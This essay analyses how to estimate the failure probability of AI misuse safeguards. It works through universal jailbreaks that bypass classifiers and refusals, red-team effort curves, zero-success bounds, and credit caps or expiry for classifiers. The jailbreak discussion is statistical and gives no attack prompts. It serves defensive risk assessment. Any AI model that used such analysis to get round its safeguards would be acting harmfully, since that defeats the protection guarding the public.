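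An attack success rate measured in a test can be a good estimate for one kind of attacker and a very bad one for another. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compared seven safeguards against one class of attack. A guard model, which screens prompts separately, cut the success rate from about 74% to 3%, while five of the other six safeguards made no clear difference. The 3% would be a fair estimate for attackers who use that class of attack, but it could be far too low for those who study the guard model first. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against jailbreaks.

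### An example with two kinds of attacker

Suppose 2% of harmful attempts use a working universal jailbreak and the classifier misses 1% of the rest. An attempt here means a person's whole effort to get the help they need, not a single request.

PFD = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01 ≈ 0.03

If credits come in powers of ten, this supports a credit of 10 but not of 100. The table shows how the result changes with the share of attempts that use a universal jailbreak, when the classifier still misses 1% of the others:

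| Attempts with a universal jailbreak | PFD | Credit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.01 | 100 |
| 2% | 0.03 | 10 |
| 9% | 0.099 | 10 |
| 10% | 0.109 | 1 (none) |

A credit of 10 would still hold if the true share were four times the assumed 2%, but a credit of 100 leaves no room for underestimating the share. Even if the developer improved the classifier until it missed only 0.1% of the other attempts, the share would have to stay below about 0.9% to support a credit of 100.

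Red teams (people who attack a system to test it) can show that a universal jailbreak exists and how long it took them to find. They don't measure the 2%, which depends on how many people attempt misuse and how many of them have such a jailbreak. The developer's logs don't show this either. Out of 1,000 attempts, the developer would see about 970 blocked ones, while the 20 with a working jailbreak might set off no flags at all. The best available method is probably to wait until somebody reports a jailbreak, then search old conversations for it and count the people who used it. That would give a minimum, since it leaves out jailbreaks nobody has reported.

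The average can also understate the risk from the attackers who matter most. If the people with jailbreaks are ten times as likely as the others to cause harm once they have the model's help, the classifier leaves about 18% of the expected harm, which is too much to support even a credit of 10.

share of harm remaining = (0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × 0.01) / (0.02 × 10 + 0.98) ≈ 0.18

Brown and Cox show that pooling results can even reverse a comparison. In their invented data, attack B succeeds more often than attack A for both elite attackers (91% versus 50%) and ordinary attackers (10% versus 5%). Attack A has the higher overall success rate, 46% versus 11%, only because the elite attackers nearly always chose it. A red team's average over beginners and experts could mislead in the same way.

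A universal jailbreak usually gets past both the model's trained refusals and the classifier, so an analyst shouldn't multiply separate credits for the two. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) recommends replacing LOPA with fault tree analysis when safeguards depend on each other. A fault tree can represent a single cause that disables several safeguards, which would correct the multiplication, but the analyst would still have to supply the 2% figure.

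### What zero successes can establish

The 0.3% limit that FAR.AI derived from 1,000 failed random attacks follows a general rule. If none of n independent random trials succeeds, the true success rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. About 30 trials without a success would support a PFD below 0.1, and about 300 would support one below 0.01. The rule covers only attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test, so FAR.AI's limit doesn't extend to experts, who did far better than random search against the two weaker models. The rule also can't be applied to the hours spent in a bug bounty, because an hour is not an independent trial. To bound a PFD this way, a tester would need a random sample of real misuse attempts, including those that developers fail to notice.

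### Measuring effort

Littlewood and colleagues suggest measuring how much effort an attacker needs. Their security function gives the probability that a system survives a given amount of effort:

R(e) = P(E > e)

Here E is the effort needed for the next breach, and e is the effort an attacker has spent so far. Effort is hard to reduce to one number because it can include money, time, skill and practice on other systems. *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* adds education and computing time to the list.

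FAR.AI's estimated cost of finding a jailbreak is a measure of this kind. Timm and colleagues also correct it for near-duplicates, so that ten variations on one technique count for less than ten different techniques, because an attacker who doesn't think of the technique won't find any of its variations.

The main objection is that knowing how much effort it takes to break a safeguard isn't enough to calculate its probability of failure on demand (PFD), because the analyst also has to know how much effort attackers will spend. Suppose a safeguard takes skilled attackers 100 hours to break on average, with a constant chance of success in each hour. A skilled attacker who spends 10 hours then has about a 10% chance of breaking it, and one who spends 100 hours has about a 63% chance.

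P(break within h hours) = 1 − e^(−h/100)

| Attacker gives up after | Chance of a break | Credit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 hours | 10% | About 10 |
| 40 hours | 33% | About 3 |
| 200 hours | 86% | About 1.2 |

The same safeguard can face attackers who spend very different amounts of effort. Littlewood and colleagues usefully treat resistance to a stated amount of effort as a property of the system, and the effort attackers will spend as a property of its environment. A tester can therefore measure the resistance without guessing who will attack, and a risk analyst can then apply the result separately to a bored teenager and to an intelligence service.

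That division of labour makes sense, but two problems remain. The assumption of a constant chance of success is doubtful, because attackers who learn should do better in later hours and attackers who run out of ideas should do worse. The measurement can also suddenly become useless. Once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, the next attacker needs minutes, as UK AISI's expert did with the older of its two biology systems. Any effort figure should therefore be dated, and the measurement repeated regularly.

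### Credit with a cap or an expiry date

A company or regulator could also accept that a classifier's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is uncertain and limit how much credit the classifier may receive. Process safety offers a precedent, since analysts can assign a conventional PFD of 0.1 to an operator's response to an alarm without having measured that particular operator. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023) also lists this value. Capping a classifier's credit at a tenfold risk reduction would be a similar convention.

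One objection is that a cap is arbitrary. It is too generous to a classifier with a widely known universal jailbreak, and it gives a developer no reason to improve a classifier that already qualifies for 10. The first problem disappears if 10 is only a maximum, which a developer must earn and can lose by failing a test. The second problem remains, but the example with two kinds of attacker suggests that developers could rarely justify more than 10 anyway, because they can't show that almost nobody has a universal jailbreak. Giving too little credit is also a safer mistake than giving too much, because it would push a company to add other safeguards, such as identity checks, instead of relying on protection that isn't there.

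Credit could also expire unless somebody repeats the test. Its lifetime should depend on how often new jailbreaks appear and how long they stay open:

share of time with an open jailbreak ≈ jailbreaks per year × years until each is fixed

If attackers find a universal jailbreak twice a year and the developer takes a month to discover and fix each one, attackers have a working jailbreak about 17% of the time. If the developer takes only a week, the share falls to about 4%. If everyone who attempts misuse at those times knows the jailbreak, taking a month rules out a credit of 10, but taking a week could still allow it.

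This average assumes that attackers arrive at random times. Brown and Cox point out that patient attackers wait until their chances are good, so someone prepared to wait half a year might have an open jailbreak available nearly every time. A fixed expiry date doesn't help against such an attacker. The best remedy is to make credit lapse after certain events as well as on a date. A newly reported universal jailbreak, for example, would immediately reduce the credit to zero, and the developer would have to restrict access or rely on other safeguards until someone had verified the fix. Secret jailbreaks wouldn't trigger this lapse, which is another reason for the cap.

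### From red-team hours to a risk estimate

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. In their safety case, Clymer and colleagues estimate how many people would give up because the safeguards slow them down, rather than assigning the classifier a fixed probability of failure on demand (PFD). UK AISI offers this safety case in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* as one approach among several.

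The hypothetical developer has experts write a set of harmful requests that represents one path to a disaster. Red-team members then try to get answers by any means a novice could use, including buying jailbreaks on black markets. They receive bonuses for success and hold no shares in the company. Each member's results form a curve that relates hours spent to requests answered.

The developer doesn't ban red-team accounts, since bans would interrupt the search. Instead, it records when a ban would have happened and adds the time needed to get a new account, which a second team measures. This would help answer OpenAI's complaint that tests without bans exaggerate the danger.

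The developer then combines the curves with estimates from threat experts:

risk per year = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D the damage from a successful one, p(t) the chance of success after working for time t, and f(t) the distribution of how long people keep trying. Safeguards change p(t) by delaying progress. If a novice sends Q requests per day to an unprotected model, r requests take r/Q days. Evading the safeguards for those requests takes an additional time E(r), so the novice reaches the same chance of success later:

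p with safeguards (r/Q + E(r)) = p without safeguards (r/Q)

Suppose ten novices a year make an attempt. With an unprotected model, 60 days of work gives each a 10% chance of success, and for simplicity they have no chance before then and no better chance afterwards. Evading the safeguards adds 90 days. If 30% of the novices would keep going for 60 days but only 5% for 150, the expected number of successes is

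without safeguards: 10 × 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.3 per year

with safeguards: 10 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.05 per year

The safeguards have reduced the risk sixfold, which roughly corresponds to a credit of 6. The developer also subtracts the risk that would exist without the model. If 2% of the novices would persist long enough to reach the same 10% chance unaided, 0.02 successes a year would happen anyway, and the model with its safeguards adds 0.03.

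The model makes six assumptions:

- Novices can't succeed in less than two weeks.
- The number of attempts per year is fixed, and attempts are spread evenly over time.
- Attempts are independent of each other.
- The AI system affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes.
- Novices make the same requests in the same order as they would with an unprotected model.
- They send a fixed number of requests per day and gain nothing from sending more.

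Clymer and colleagues admit that some of these assumptions are false but say that cautious estimates can compensate. Independence is the hardest to accept, because one shared jailbreak helps many people at once. They address this by simulating a sudden and complete collapse of the safeguards. In the example run, risk takes three months to cross the developer's limit, so a developer that promises to respond within one month has time to act. The simulation assumes that after the collapse the system behaves like an unprotected model, and that a user's further progress depends only on their chance of success so far and on the system in use. It also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try or when, which is doubtful because news of a working jailbreak could attract the patient attackers whom Brown and Cox describe.

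The safety case also covers only novices, which the paper defines as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. It works best for harms that take weeks or months of work. A cyberattack that takes an afternoon would be over long before a one-month response, and Clymer and colleagues leave fast-moving threats as an open problem. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates losses from cyberattacks, but it assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system, so its estimates don't account for safeguards.

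A more basic objection is that the method replaces one unmeasured number with several. Red teams can't measure how many attackers have a universal jailbreak or how long a would-be poisoner will persist. Experts have to estimate both, and Brown and Cox complain that experts often disagree in such judgements and that nobody can reproduce them independently.

Clymer and colleagues call their method a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but think an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. Its advantage over a PFD alone is that readers can see the guesses behind the result. In the example, a critic who thinks that 15% of novices, not 5%, would persist for 150 days can change that one number and find that the safeguards only halve the risk.
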